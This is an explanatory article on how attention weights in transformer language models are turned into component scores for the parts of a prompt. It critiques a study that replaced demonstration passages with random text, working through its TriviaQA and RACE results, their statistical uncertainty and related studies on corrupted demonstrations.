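# What attention scores show about how language models use the parts of a prompt

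## Prompts, attention weights and how they become a score

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A user can give the model a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. In-context learning means performing a task from such examples without changing the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

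Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this ability in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They compared prompts with no demonstrations, or worked examples ("zero-shot"), with one ("one-shot"), and with typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"), about as many as GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens allowed. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

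It is still unclear why demonstrations help, and one popular way to investigate is to look at attention weights, the numbers inside the model that set how heavily each token draws on each earlier token. A researcher can record these weights, add them up for each part of the prompt, and infer which parts the model uses. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Lost in the Passage* for prompts whose demonstrations contain long reading passages. They found that the passages received little attention, and took this as support for their view that the model fails to connect a passage with its answer. How well attention weights support this kind of inference depends partly on what a weight is and how billions of them are combined into one number per prompt part.

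### A prompt and its components

Here is a small reading-comprehension prompt with two demonstrations.

| Prompt component | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer each question from the passage. |
| Demonstration 1, passage | The ferry to Skarn leaves at nine. Dogs travel free. |
| Demonstration 1, question | When does the ferry leave? |
| Demonstration 1, answer | At nine |
| Demonstration 2, passage | Mina planted beans in April and picked them in July. |
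| Demonstration 2, question | What did Mina plant? |
| Demonstration 2, answer | Beans |
| Query passage | The museum shut in 1998 after a flood. It reopened two years later. |
| Query question | Why did the museum shut? |

The query is the final item, whose answer the model must supply. A prompt component is any stretch of the prompt with one role, so each row above is a component. Studies often pool the demonstration passages into one component, and likewise the demonstration questions and answers. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the context as a set $C = \{I, s(x_1,y_1), \ldots, s(x_k,y_k)\}$, which contains an optional instruction $I$ and $k$ demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs an input $x$ with an output $y$ in a written template $s$. The model then scores possible outputs for a new input $x$ given $C$. In the museum prompt, $k$ is 2 and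 every input is a passage plus a question.

Sun and colleagues' TriviaQA prompts have the same structure, with a second block of instructions between the demonstrations and the query. In the prompts for their other task, writing plausible wrong answers for exam questions, the passage comes after the question and the correct answer.

Demonstration passages take up much of the prompt. With four demonstrations, removing the passages cut the average TriviaQA prompt from a length of 2,781 to 670, so they made up about three quarters of it. Yet they contain nothing the query needs. For example, passages about ferries or beans don't explain why a museum shut. At most, they can show how an answer relates to its passage, for instance that the answer is a short phrase copied from the passage. The question and answer alone already show that answers should be short.

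### From tokens to attention weights

Nearly all of the models discussed here are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. Information in a passage can therefore reach the position where the model produces its answer only through attention.

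Within a layer, several attention heads run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, or 9,216 heads in all.

In a model that generates text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the museum prompt, the ferry passage comes before the question about the ferry, so the passage's tokens cannot attend to the question. The question's tokens can attend to the passage, and the answer's tokens can attend to both. Information from the passage may therefore travel in two steps, first into the question's vectors in one layer and then to a later position in a higher layer. The last position's attention to the passage does not measure this indirect route.

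For each position $i$, a head computes three vectors from the token's current vector by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. (The query vector has nothing to do with the prompt's query; the field uses the word twice.) The head compares the query vector of the reading position with the key vector of every position it may read, and turns the results into weights:

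$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{n=1}^{i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad j \le i$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dot products tend to grow with $d$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps them in a range where training works well. The softmax function takes the exponential of each scaled product and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a position can read three tokens and the scaled products are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

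The head then outputs a weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Under these formulas, the weights at one reading position always sum to 1, so a token's weight depends on how many tokens share that total. Under perfectly even attention, a token gets 0.01 in a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.001 in a prompt of 1,000. The weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to the head, and much of the excess weight often goes to an "attention sink", usually the first token.

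The other consequence is that a weight gives only how much the head scales the value vector $v_j$, not what $v_j$ holds or how large it is. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, complain that analysts often treat a large attention weight as evidence of importance while ignoring the value vector.

### From a table of weights to a score

For a prompt of $T$ tokens, each head produces a table with $T$ rows and $T$ columns. Row $i$ holds the attention weights from position $i$ to every position in the prompt. Entries to the right of the diagonal are zero because a position cannot attend to later tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives about half a million nonzero weights per head, or about 4.6 billion across all heads in a model of GPT-3's size, which is too many to inspect one by one. A component attention score reduces these weights to a single number per component, and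 the analyst must make a series of choices to compute it.

The routine first step is to identify which tokens belong to which component of the prompt. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark of idioms across languages, locates each span of text by its character positions and converts those to token positions.

The next choice is the reading position, meaning the row of the table. Sun and colleagues use the first generated token, while *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning, averages over all the tokens of the answer. The two methods can give different results. If the model answers the museum question with "After a flood", the first token mostly settles how the answer begins, and the position that produces "flood" might well attend to a different part of the prompt.

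The next step is to average over heads, and usually over layers. Write $L$ for the number of layers, $H$ for the number of heads in each, and $t$ for the reading position. The averaged weight on token $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{t,i}$$

Averaging attention is convenient but discards a lot of information. Suppose one head out of 32 puts 0.64 of its attention on the demonstration passages and the other 31 put none there. The average is 0.02, which makes it look as if the passages were mostly ignored, even though one head puts most of its attention on them. Averaging over layers can also hide a passage that matters only in the early layers. *InfoMem* (2026), which scores pieces of long documents by the attention they receive, uses only the last layer. *RAVE* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, reports both an average over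 all layers and a layer-by-layer version. Sun and colleagues also treat layers separately.

What remains is one averaged weight per token, and the analyst has to combine these over the component. For a component $S$ with $|S|$ tokens there are two obvious ways:

$$\text{total}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i, \qquad \text{mean}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} a_i$$

Totals sum to 1 if the components cover everything the position can read, whereas means have no fixed sum. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses this property of totals to split attention between images, prompt text and previously generated text.

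### Mean against total

The choice between mean and total can reverse a result. Suppose a prompt contains a passage of 100 tokens and a question of 5, and each passage token gets a weight of 0.004 and each question token 0.04. The question's mean weight is then ten times the passage's. But the passage's total weight is 100 × 0.004 = 0.4, twice the question's total of 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. The remaining 0.4 goes to the rest of the prompt. From the same weights, a researcher who reports only means will write that the model gives little attention to passages, and one who reports only totals will write that the passage is the model's main source.

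Each measure has a known bias. Totals favour long components, because if attention were spread evenly, a component's total would equal its share of the tokens. *From Reasoning to Answer* found low attention to the user's question and instructions, and suggested that this might partly reflect how short the questions were. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) uses the mean to compare images with text because the two differ so much in length.

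Means have the opposite problem, because filler lowers a component's score. Suppose one token of the 100-token passage gets 0.2 and the other 99 share another 0.2. The mean is still 0.004, a tenth of the question's, although that one token gets five times the weight of any token in the question. This is plausible for a reading passage, where the answer may be a single word. Alongside its total, *InfoMem* computes the largest weight on any single token, which would reveal such a case.

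A small mean is also hard to judge without a baseline. In *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026), a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each context token about 0.0002. A head that puts essentially all of its attention on the relevant half of the context still gives each of those tokens only 0.0004.

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, build the baseline into the score. Their "attention lift" divides a component's total by its share of the tokens:

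$$\text{lift}(S) = \frac{\text{total}(S)}{|S|/T} = T \cdot \text{mean}(S)$$

Lift is the mean multiplied by the length of the prompt, as the right-hand side shows. Within one prompt it ranks components exactly as the mean does, so it doesn't resolve whether to use the mean or the total. It does add a baseline, because a component has a lift of 1 when it gets the share it would get if attention were spread evenly over the prompt. If the toy prompt has 250 tokens, the passage has a lift of 1 and the question has a lift of 10. If the prompt has 500 tokens and the weights stay the same, the passage has a lift of 2, which is twice its even share, so it would be odd to say that it gets "little attention".

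Total attention and attention per token sometimes support the same conclusion. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports both for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Image tokens made up 64% of the input, but in the deeper layers the short standing instructions at the start of the prompt received 85% of all attention, and 472 times as much per token as the image. When the two measures disagree, as in the toy example, researchers need to state which one they used and why.

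### Where attention goes, and whether the prediction depends on it

A component score measures where attention goes, given the choices above. The experiments on demonstration passages also test whether the model's prediction depends on what it attends to. To find out, a researcher has to change something, such as the text of a passage or the attention weights, and see whether the prediction changes.

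Attention scores only partly show how much a model's output depends on each part of the prompt. Sun and colleagues write that their attention analysis, "to some extent, reflects the influence of the prompt's components on the generation". They are right to qualify the claim. A token can receive a large weight but supply a value vector that adds almost nothing, and a passage can receive a tiny weight from the last position but still affect it through the question's tokens. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, describe an extensive debate over whether attention weights can explain predictions at all. They note that the alternative, deleting or altering input, can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data.

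*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measured how much attention certain marker tokens gave to the tokens of their own names in a model with 448 heads, and compared this with the effect of interventions. Across groups of four layers, blocking tended to change the model's behaviour most in the groups with more of this attention, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match in order, 0 no relation). Across single heads, the correlation between a head's attention and the effect of disabling that head was 0.01. A heavily averaged score may therefore indicate something about dependence in a group of layers, while a picture of one striking head, the kind that often illustrates papers, may give no information about dependence.

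## Replacing the passages in worked examples with random text

If a model depends on the passages in its worked examples, its answers should get worse when random text replaces those passages. Sun and colleagues tested this before measuring attention, and their argument rests mainly on the result. On question answering, both of their models did slightly better with random text than with real passages. On their other task, writing wrong answers for exam questions, real passages often gave better results.

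### Two kinds of nonsense

Both question-answering models date from 2023 and accept prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 ("Mistral") has 7 billion parameters and was further trained to follow instructions. Llama2-13B-longlora-32k-ft ("the long-context Llama") has 13 billion parameters and was further trained on long inputs.

The questions come from the version of TriviaQA that Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) prepared for *LongBench*, a collection of 21 long-text datasets. Each test item has its own passage and 2 to 25 demonstrations. Sun and colleagues ran the models with four demonstrations and with all of them.

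The researchers replaced the demonstration passages in two ways and left the query unchanged. To make shuffled text, they drew tokens at random from the original passage and put them in random order. At half length, the passage about the ferry to Skarn might become "free ferry at Dogs nine". To make random text, they generated random numbers, each standing for a token in the model's vocabulary, so nothing from the original passage remains. Their example mixes English words such as "recipe" and "Malaysia" with scraps of code, Cyrillic and Chinese. With four demonstrations, the replacement was 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 as long as the original.

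They scored the answers by exact match and F1. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as a reference answer. F1 also gives credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer). If the reference is "at nine" and the model writes "It leaves at nine", precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67, while exact match is 0.

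### Results on TriviaQA

Each cell gives F1, then exact match, both out of 100.

| Prompt | Mistral | Long-context Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 47.95 / 27.0 | 74.43 / 66.5 |
| Four demonstrations, full passages | 68.52 / 56.0 | 85.00 / 80.5 |
| Random text, 1/8 length | 73.60 / 62.5 | 88.32 / 83.0 |
| Random text, 1/4 length | 74.46 / 63.5 | 88.99 / 84.5 |
| Random text, 1/2 length | 72.83 / 61.5 | 88.15 / 83.5 |
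| Random text, 3/4 length | 71.97 / 61.0 | 87.30 / 82.5 |
| Shuffled text, 1/8 length | 71.11 / 59.5 | 86.59 / 82.0 |
| Shuffled text, 1/4 length | 70.24 / 59.5 | 86.87 / 82.5 |
| Shuffled text, 1/2 length | 72.15 / 60.5 | 88.70 / 84.5 |
| Shuffled text, 3/4 length | 68.76 / 58.0 | 87.89 / 84.0 |
| No passages | 73.52 / 63.0 | 71.21 / 67.5 |
| Full passages, random questions | 63.51 / 49.5 | 80.70 / 77.0 |
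| Full passages, random answers | 64.18 / 50.0 | 7.29 / 7.0 |

All eight replacements produced higher F1 scores than the full passages on both models, with average gains of 3.37 points on Mistral and 2.85 on the long-context Llama. Sun and colleagues conclude that models "cannot capture the intrinsic relationship" between a demonstration passage and its answer.

Removing the passages altogether affected the two models very differently. Mistral did about as well without passages as with the best random text, but the long-context Llama dropped from 88.99 to 71.21, so it needed some text in the passage slot, even gibberish. This may be because the query has a passage before its question, and demonstrations without passages no longer match that layout.

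The Llama figure also contradicts the paper's statement that all in-context results improve significantly on the zero-shot ones. With four demonstrations that had no passages, the long-context Llama had a lower F1 than with no demonstrations (71.21 against 74.43), and its exact match rose only from 66.5 to 67.5. The demonstrations clearly helped this model only when there was some text in the passage slot.

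The demonstrations probably helped Mistral mainly by showing it how short an answer should be. Without demonstrations, its exact match was 27.0, far below its F1 of 47.95, as would happen if it often added extra words to a correct answer. Four questions with short answers, and no passages, raised exact match to 63.0. If so, including passages in the demonstrations would have helped little.

Random answers lowered the long-context Llama's F1 far more than random passages did. It fell to 7.29, presumably because the model continued the pattern and produced more gibberish. Mistral lost only about 4 points and stayed well above its zero-shot score. In another Mistral test, with half of the available demonstrations and random passages at 1/8 length, F1 was 74.97. With the passages still random, it fell to 69.48 when the questions were also random, 69.57 when the answers were also random, and 66.68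 when both were.

Full passages took too much memory when the prompt included all the demonstrations, so there is no score for real passages in that setting. Prompts with random text at 1/8 length scored 78.98 on Mistral and 88.90 on the long-context Llama, while prompts without passages scored about 75.3 on both.

### How much 200 questions can settle

Exact match in these results always moves in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 test questions, and Bai and colleagues list exactly 200 for their TriviaQA set. With a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error is

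$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the long-context Llama with full passages, $p$ is 0.805 and the standard error is 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points. For Mistral with full passages, the interval is about ±7 points. The average gains in exact match from using random text, 2.8 points on the Llama and 4.75 on Mistral, are within these intervals.

That comparison is a little too harsh, because every condition used the same questions. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many questions changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. The long-context Llama answered 8 more questions correctly with quarter-length random text than with full passages. If 12 questions improved and 4 got worse, the gain is 8/√16, or 2 standard errors, which is borderline evidence. If 24 improved and 16 got worse, it is 8/√40, or 1.3 standard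 errors, which could easily be chance. Sun and colleagues do not report these counts. The eight replacements are also not independent confirmations, because they share the same questions and the same full-passage baseline.

The evidence that random text beats real passages is weak, but there is better evidence that real passages bring no large benefit on this task. Even if we treat the two Llama runs as separate samples, which probably makes the interval too wide, the data rule out an advantage of more than about 3 points for full passages over quarter-length random text. Removing the passages altogether led to 34 fewer right answers than using quarter-length random text, a difference of about four standard errors and far more than noise would explain.

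### The replacements were also shorter

The real passages always appeared at full length, while the random text that replaced them was never more than three quarters as long. A model might therefore do better with random text just because the prompt is shorter. With every demonstration included, the prompts averaged 8,300, probably in words, since Bai and colleagues give an average of 8,209 words for the same set.

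Mistral's scores fit this explanation fairly well. The model did well with no passages, and its F1 with shuffled text at 3/4 length was 68.76, almost the same as with full passages. The long-context Llama's scores fit it less well, because even with the longest replacements they were 2 to 3 points higher than with full passages.

Full-length random text would have separated the two explanations. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) used such a control on 12 open models, but the task was news classification and the study measured the models' internal vectors rather than accuracy. Ovcharov replaced the demonstrations with random text of equal length and compared how far each version moved the vector at the position where the model gives its answer. Random text produced 79% of the shift from real demonstrations in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 14% in Granite 3.1 8B. Prompt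 length alone can therefore change a model's internal state a great deal, though the amount varies widely between models.

Research on retrieval, where a system adds documents to the prompt to help a model answer, gives another reason for caution. *The Power of Noise* (2024) added randomly chosen documents to prompts that already contained the right one, without the expected drop in accuracy. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) found that meaningless strings of words improved accuracy. But *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk and Aliannejadi, 2026) repeated the random-document experiments and found that the benefit appeared, shrank or vanished with small changes to the prompt's wording and the limit on answer length. Answers that were cut off or malformed contributed substantially to this pattern. A similar effect could account for some of Sun and colleagues' gains, because they used a single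 prompt template per task and exact match is very sensitive to the form of an answer.

### Writing wrong answers for exam questions

The second task uses RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams. For each multiple-choice question, the model must write three wrong options, called distractors. Sun and colleagues added a third model for this task, Llama-2-13B-Chat, which was trained for dialogue.

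They measured quality by average BLEU, which compares word sequences in the model's distractors with those in the exam's own, and higher is better. Pairwise BLEU compares the model's three distractors with one another. Lower is better here, because a high value means the distractors are nearly the same. The table gives average BLEU with pairwise BLEU in brackets. All prompts except those in the first row have four demonstrations.

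| Prompt | Mistral | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Long-context Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 6.46 (25.28) | 4.32 (38.52) | 8.06 (86.18) |
| Full passages | 6.10 (24.41) | 6.01 (19.95) | 5.93 (37.35) |
| Shuffled text, 1/2 length | 5.46 (26.65) | 5.32 (25.46) | 6.18 (42.96) |
| Shuffled text, 1/4 length | 5.38 (28.23) | 5.29 (25.87) | 7.91 (64.08) |
| Random text, 1/2 length | 4.81 (29.50) | 5.35 (25.03) | 6.50 (42.00) |
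| Random text, 1/4 length | 4.96 (30.24) | 5.47 (27.36) | 7.33 (53.34) |
| No passages | 4.49 (31.54) | 4.75 (28.49) | 8.58 (91.68) |

Sun and colleagues interpret these results as the same insensitivity they saw on TriviaQA, but the four-demonstration results only weakly support this interpretation. Among the prompts with demonstrations, full passages gave Mistral and Llama-2-13B-Chat their best average BLEU and gave all three models their most varied distractors. On Mistral, the order is what we would expect if content mattered: real passages first, then shuffled words from those passages, then random text, then nothing.

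The long-context Llama seems to be an exception, since its average BLEU was lowest with real passages, but this is poor evidence that nonsense works as well as a passage. Its average BLEU rose almost in step with its pairwise BLEU. When average BLEU was 8.58, its highest with demonstrations, pairwise BLEU was 91.68, which means the model wrote nearly the same distractor three times, and that is useless for an exam.

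Results were more mixed with other numbers of demonstrations. With one demonstration, Llama-2-13B-Chat did worst with the full passage (2.94) and best with no passage (4.12). With two, Mistral again did best with full passages, scoring 6.08, while no replacement scored above 5.37. Each score is an average over three sets of demonstrations, but the paper doesn't report the spread across sets, so it is hard to tell how much a gap of half a point means.

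Mistral also scored higher on RACE with no demonstrations (6.46) than with any set of demonstrations, real or altered. Since demonstrations did not help Mistral by this measure, RACE is a weak test of which part of a demonstration helps.

In a separate test on Llama-2-13B-Chat, Sun and colleagues put lists of several questions, answers and distractors into each demonstration. With four full-passage demonstrations, average BLEU fell from 6.01 to 2.72, and the model copied the list format into its output. They contrast this drop with the small effect of random passages. However, the lists changed the output format shown in the demonstrations, while random passages do not, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much a passage's content matters.

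### Compressed passages

If real passages help only a little and take up space, keeping only their useful parts might work better. Sun and colleagues tried two approaches. The first keeps the five sentences most similar to the demonstration's question, as measured by BM25 or ROUGE, two standard measures of word overlap. The second uses the tools LLMLingua and LongLLMLingua, which decide which words to drop based on a language model's predictions.

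On TriviaQA with Mistral, random and shuffled text averaged an F1 of 78.60, compared with about 71.3 for the two compression tools and about 67 to 68 for sentence selection. Deleting the passages also beat every compression method, with 75.31. The order reversed on RACE, where all six compression methods gave Llama-2-13B-Chat a higher average BLEU than the best random or shuffled text, with both four and eight demonstrations. With eight, the best compression method reached 6.43 and the best random or shuffled text 5.59. Sun and colleagues describe the gains as about 0.5 points and consider them too small to show that the model connects passages with distractors. That caution is reasonable, but it should also apply to the small advantages of random and shuffled text on TriviaQA.

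### Earlier experiments that corrupted demonstrations

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave an early, surprising example of what models tolerate in demonstrations. The researchers tested models of up to 175 billion parameters on classification and multiple-choice tasks. They put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and gave each input a label picked at random from the possible ones, so a happy sentence might carry the label "negative". Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points.

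Other changes lowered accuracy more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text, accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tested. When they used random English words as labels, models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. Leaving the inputs out was worse than replacing them with unrelated sentences. They concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format, while the model already learned the skill in training.

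In *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on ten models and ten datasets, including two tasks in which the model writes its own answer. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, averaged 42.6 with intact prompts. Its average was 40.7 with random web sentences as demonstration inputs, 17.0 with no inputs, and 1.8 with random words as labels. The long-context Llama followed the same pattern on TriviaQA. Unrelated text lowered its score a little, an empty slot lowered it much more, and random answers lowered it the most.

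The effect of random text may depend on model size. In the same experiments, random web sentences lowered Llama-2-70B's score from 64.5 to 50.5, a much larger drop than for most of the smaller models. Sun and colleagues tested no models above 13 billion parameters, which they list as a limitation.

This earlier work also suggests a different reading of the TriviaQA result. A model may do equally well with random passages because it already learned in training how answers relate to passages, rather than because it cannot learn this from demonstrations. If so, the experiment doesn't test what the model *could* learn from a passage. TriviaQA is also a weak test because models can recall many of the answers from training, as GPT-3's zero-shot score showed.

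### Newer models, and tasks that need the context

The closest tests on models from 2026 use demonstrations with single sentences rather than long passages. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 demonstrations that each labelled a sentence as positive or negative. They then replaced every demonstration input with a neutral fact, such as "The sun rises in the east". Llama-2-7B's score fell from 100.0% to 85.6%, while the newer Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models stayed at 99.5% or above. But the newer models also scored at least 99.1% with no demonstrations, so demonstrations could raise their scores by at most 0.9 percentage points.

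Qiu and colleagues also edited the demonstration sentences to flip their sentiment, for example from "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say" that it is, and corrected the labels to match. Although the demonstrations were still correct, scores on ordinary sentences fell. Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 100.0% with irrelevant facts to 92.0% with the edited sentences, and Gemma-4-2B dropped from 99.8% to 83.2%. These models could disregard irrelevant text in the demonstrations but were still misled by relevant text, so resistance to irrelevant text doesn't show that a model ignores the content of the demonstration inputs.

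The same edited demonstrations helped when the test sentences had the same kind of negation. On these sentences, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with no demonstrations, 46.1% with the original ones and 93.9% with the edited ones. The largest Qwen3.5 model, with 27 billion parameters, was steadier, losing less than a point on ordinary sentences.

Context inside demonstrations can be essential when the task is less familiar. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), three Qwen3 models read random walks between neighbouring points on a hidden map and had to name the point two steps to the right of a given one. The walks served as the passages. The researchers removed either the walks or the task instructions from the demonstrations and concluded that the models needed both.

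*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) used tasks in which the model must work out a rule from the demonstrations. Corrupting one demonstration lowered accuracy across model sizes, even when all the others fit the correct rule. Many of the wrong answers followed the corrupted demonstration.

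## How much attention each part of the prompt received

To learn why nonsense passages did so little harm, Sun and colleagues recorded how much attention the first generated token gave to each component of the prompt. Storing attention weights takes a lot of memory, so they used only two prompts per task. On TriviaQA, one prompt had two demonstrations with full passages, and the other had half of the available demonstrations with random text a quarter as long as the passages.

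### The published scores

These are the TriviaQA scores with full passages. They measured five layers and published four.

| Component | First layer | Quarter depth | Half depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration passage | 1.86 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Demonstration question | 1.96 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 4.14 |
| Demonstration answer | 1.39 | 0.91 | 8.48 | 9.12 |
| Instruction | 23.86 | 40.67 | 20.87 | 27.74 |
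| Query passage | 4.37 | 2.19 | 5.01 | 4.26 |
| Query question | 19.59 | 68.31 | 201.2 | 59.09 |

In the first layer, a demonstration's passage, question and answer have similar scores. In later layers, the passage scores lower than the other two. In the last layer, the demonstration question scores 5 times as high as the passage, the demonstration answer 11 times and the query question 73 times. The instruction also scores high, and Sun and colleagues think this partly explains why rewording an instruction can change results so much. However, its score may be inflated because it contains the prompt's first token, which is usually an attention sink.

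On RACE, the model writes wrong answers (distractors) for exam questions. Both prompts for this task had two demonstrations, and the random text was three quarters as long as the real passages. Each cell gives the score with real passages, then with random text.

| Component | First layer | Quarter depth | Half depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration passage | 3.33 / 4.32 | 0.25 / 0.34 | 0.39 / 0.56 | 1.17 / 2.07 |
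| Demonstration question | 5.29 / 4.20 | 2.50 / 2.10 | 2.10 / 1.98 | 5.19 / 5.58 |
| Demonstration answer | 5.34 / 4.37 | 0.97 / 1.01 | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.96 |
| Demonstration distractors | 5.60 / 4.63 | 16.48 / 20.50 | 3.58 / 2.09 | 8.81 / 2.29 |
| Instruction | 6.90 / 5.62 | 27.16 / 26.06 | 26.83 / 16.23 | 16.72 / 15.49 |
| Query passage | 11.23 / 9.65 | 2.47 / 2.28 | 6.35 / 6.68 | 8.79 / 8.34 |
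| Query question | 7.46 / 6.12 | 19.65 / 17.88 | 43.04 / 36.55 | 19.30 / 15.53 |
| Query answer | 7.18 / 5.94 | 21.85 / 24.20 | 28.06 / 25.04 | 15.65 / 13.35 |

The demonstration passage scores low here too, but in the last layer it scores higher than the demonstration's correct answer (1.17 against 0.89).

Sun and colleagues also measured attention between the parts of a demonstration, which is relevant to the indirect route from a passage through its question and answer. On TriviaQA, the answer attended to its passage less than the question did, and both scores stayed below 6 after the first layer. On RACE, where the question and answer come before the passage, the distractors attended to the passage much less than the passage attended to the question or the answer.

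### The inference at its strongest

To learn from a demonstration how an answer follows from a passage, the model has to attend to the passage at some point. The first generated token seems to attend to it hardly at all, and the answer in the demonstration seems to attend to it only a little. Replacing the passage with random text barely changes the TriviaQA scores and does not make the answers worse. In the February 2025 version of the paper, Sun and colleagues write that these results confirm that models "cannot capture the cause-effect relationship" between a demonstration passage and the output. The June version drops "cause-effect" but keeps "cannot".

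Attention weights recorded on a few prompts could at most show that a model did not use the passages in those prompts, not that it cannot use such passages. Even the weaker claim depends on what the scores measure.

### Attention per token and attention per passage

Sun and colleagues report "average attention scores" without giving a unit or explaining what they average over. The scores cannot be percentages, since one is 201.2. They are probably not totals per component either. Such totals would add up to the same amount in every layer for a whole prompt, whereas the six TriviaQA scores add up to 53 in the first layer, 114 at quarter depth, 239 at half depth and 105 in the last layer.

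The scores behave like means per token. If they are, multiplying each score by the length of its component and adding the results should give about the same sum in every layer. The published prompt template has about 93 words of instructions. If the query question has about 16 words and the query passage about 470, the sums for the four layers are about 6,600, 6,300, 8,000 and 6,600. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, these come to something like 10,000, so the scores are probably mean weights in units of one ten-thousandth. A score of 0.81 would then be a mean weight of 0.000081.

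A mean per token can make a long component look unimportant, so it is worth working out the totals. Sun and colleagues do not report any. The totals below are a calculation from their published tables, and they hold only if the scores are means. Comparing the average lengths of prompts with four full demonstrations, with four demonstrations without passages, and with no demonstrations gives the length of one demonstration's passage and of everything else in it:

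$$\frac{2780.90 - 669.50}{4} \approx 528, \qquad \frac{669.50 - 580.83}{4} \approx 22$$

The passage is thus about 24 times as long as the rest of the demonstration. In the last layer its total is 528 × 0.81, or about 428. The rest consists of the question, the answer and labels such as "Question:". Even if all 22 units scored as high as the answer, their total would be only 22 × 9.12, or about 200. The same calculation for each layer gives:

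| Layer | One passage | Rest of that demonstration, at most | Both passages, share of the prompt's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 982 | 43 | 30% |
| Quarter depth | 158 | 38 | 5% |
| Half depth | 169 | 187 | 4% |
| Last | 428 | 201 | 13% |

In the last layer, the passage received at least twice as much attention as the rest of its demonstration. At half depth, the rest could have received at most slightly more than the passage, and it would have received more only if about 19 of its 22 units were answer text. TriviaQA answers are usually a few words long, so the passage probably received more attention at that depth too.

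The last column compares the passages with the whole prompt, using the rougher estimates of the query's length. The two passages made up about 63% of the prompt but received 13% of the attention in the last layer, and only 4 to 5% at quarter and half depth. The query question received nearly the same share in the last layer (14%), although its score per token was 73 times as high as the passages'.

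The result on RACE is mixed. The lengths of the two-demonstration prompts imply that each demonstration has about 397 units of passage and 38 of everything else. Based on those lengths, the passage receives more total attention than the rest of the demonstration in the first layer (1,320 against at most 211), at half depth (155 against 135) and in the last layer (464 against 332). At quarter depth, the passage receives only 99. The three distractors alone would exceed that if they had more than six words in total, which they almost certainly did. Within a demonstration, the first generated token therefore almost certainly attended more in that layer to the distractors, the text the model had to imitate, than to the passage.

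Demonstrations receive a substantial share of attention in studies that report totals. In *The Structural Attention Tax* (2026), which uses the same reading position and layer in Mistral-7B, they receive about 23%. The corresponding estimate for Sun and colleagues' TriviaQA prompt, passages included, is about 16%. *ICL-R* (2026) examines a model that takes images and text, in which demonstrations receive an average of 29.9% of the query tokens' attention. Their share falls from 53.5% in the first layer to about 25% seven layers later, with large differences between heads.

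Sun and colleagues write that "LLMs pay little attention to the demonstration passage". The totals show that this is true per token but misleading about a passage as a whole. None of this shows that the model used the passages.

### The query passage also scores low

The instructions tell the model to answer from the query passage, which contains the answer. Yet the passage's last-layer score on TriviaQA is 4.26, less than half that of the answers in the demonstrations and about a fourteenth of the query question's. This suggests that a low score per token doesn't necessarily mean the model ignores a component.

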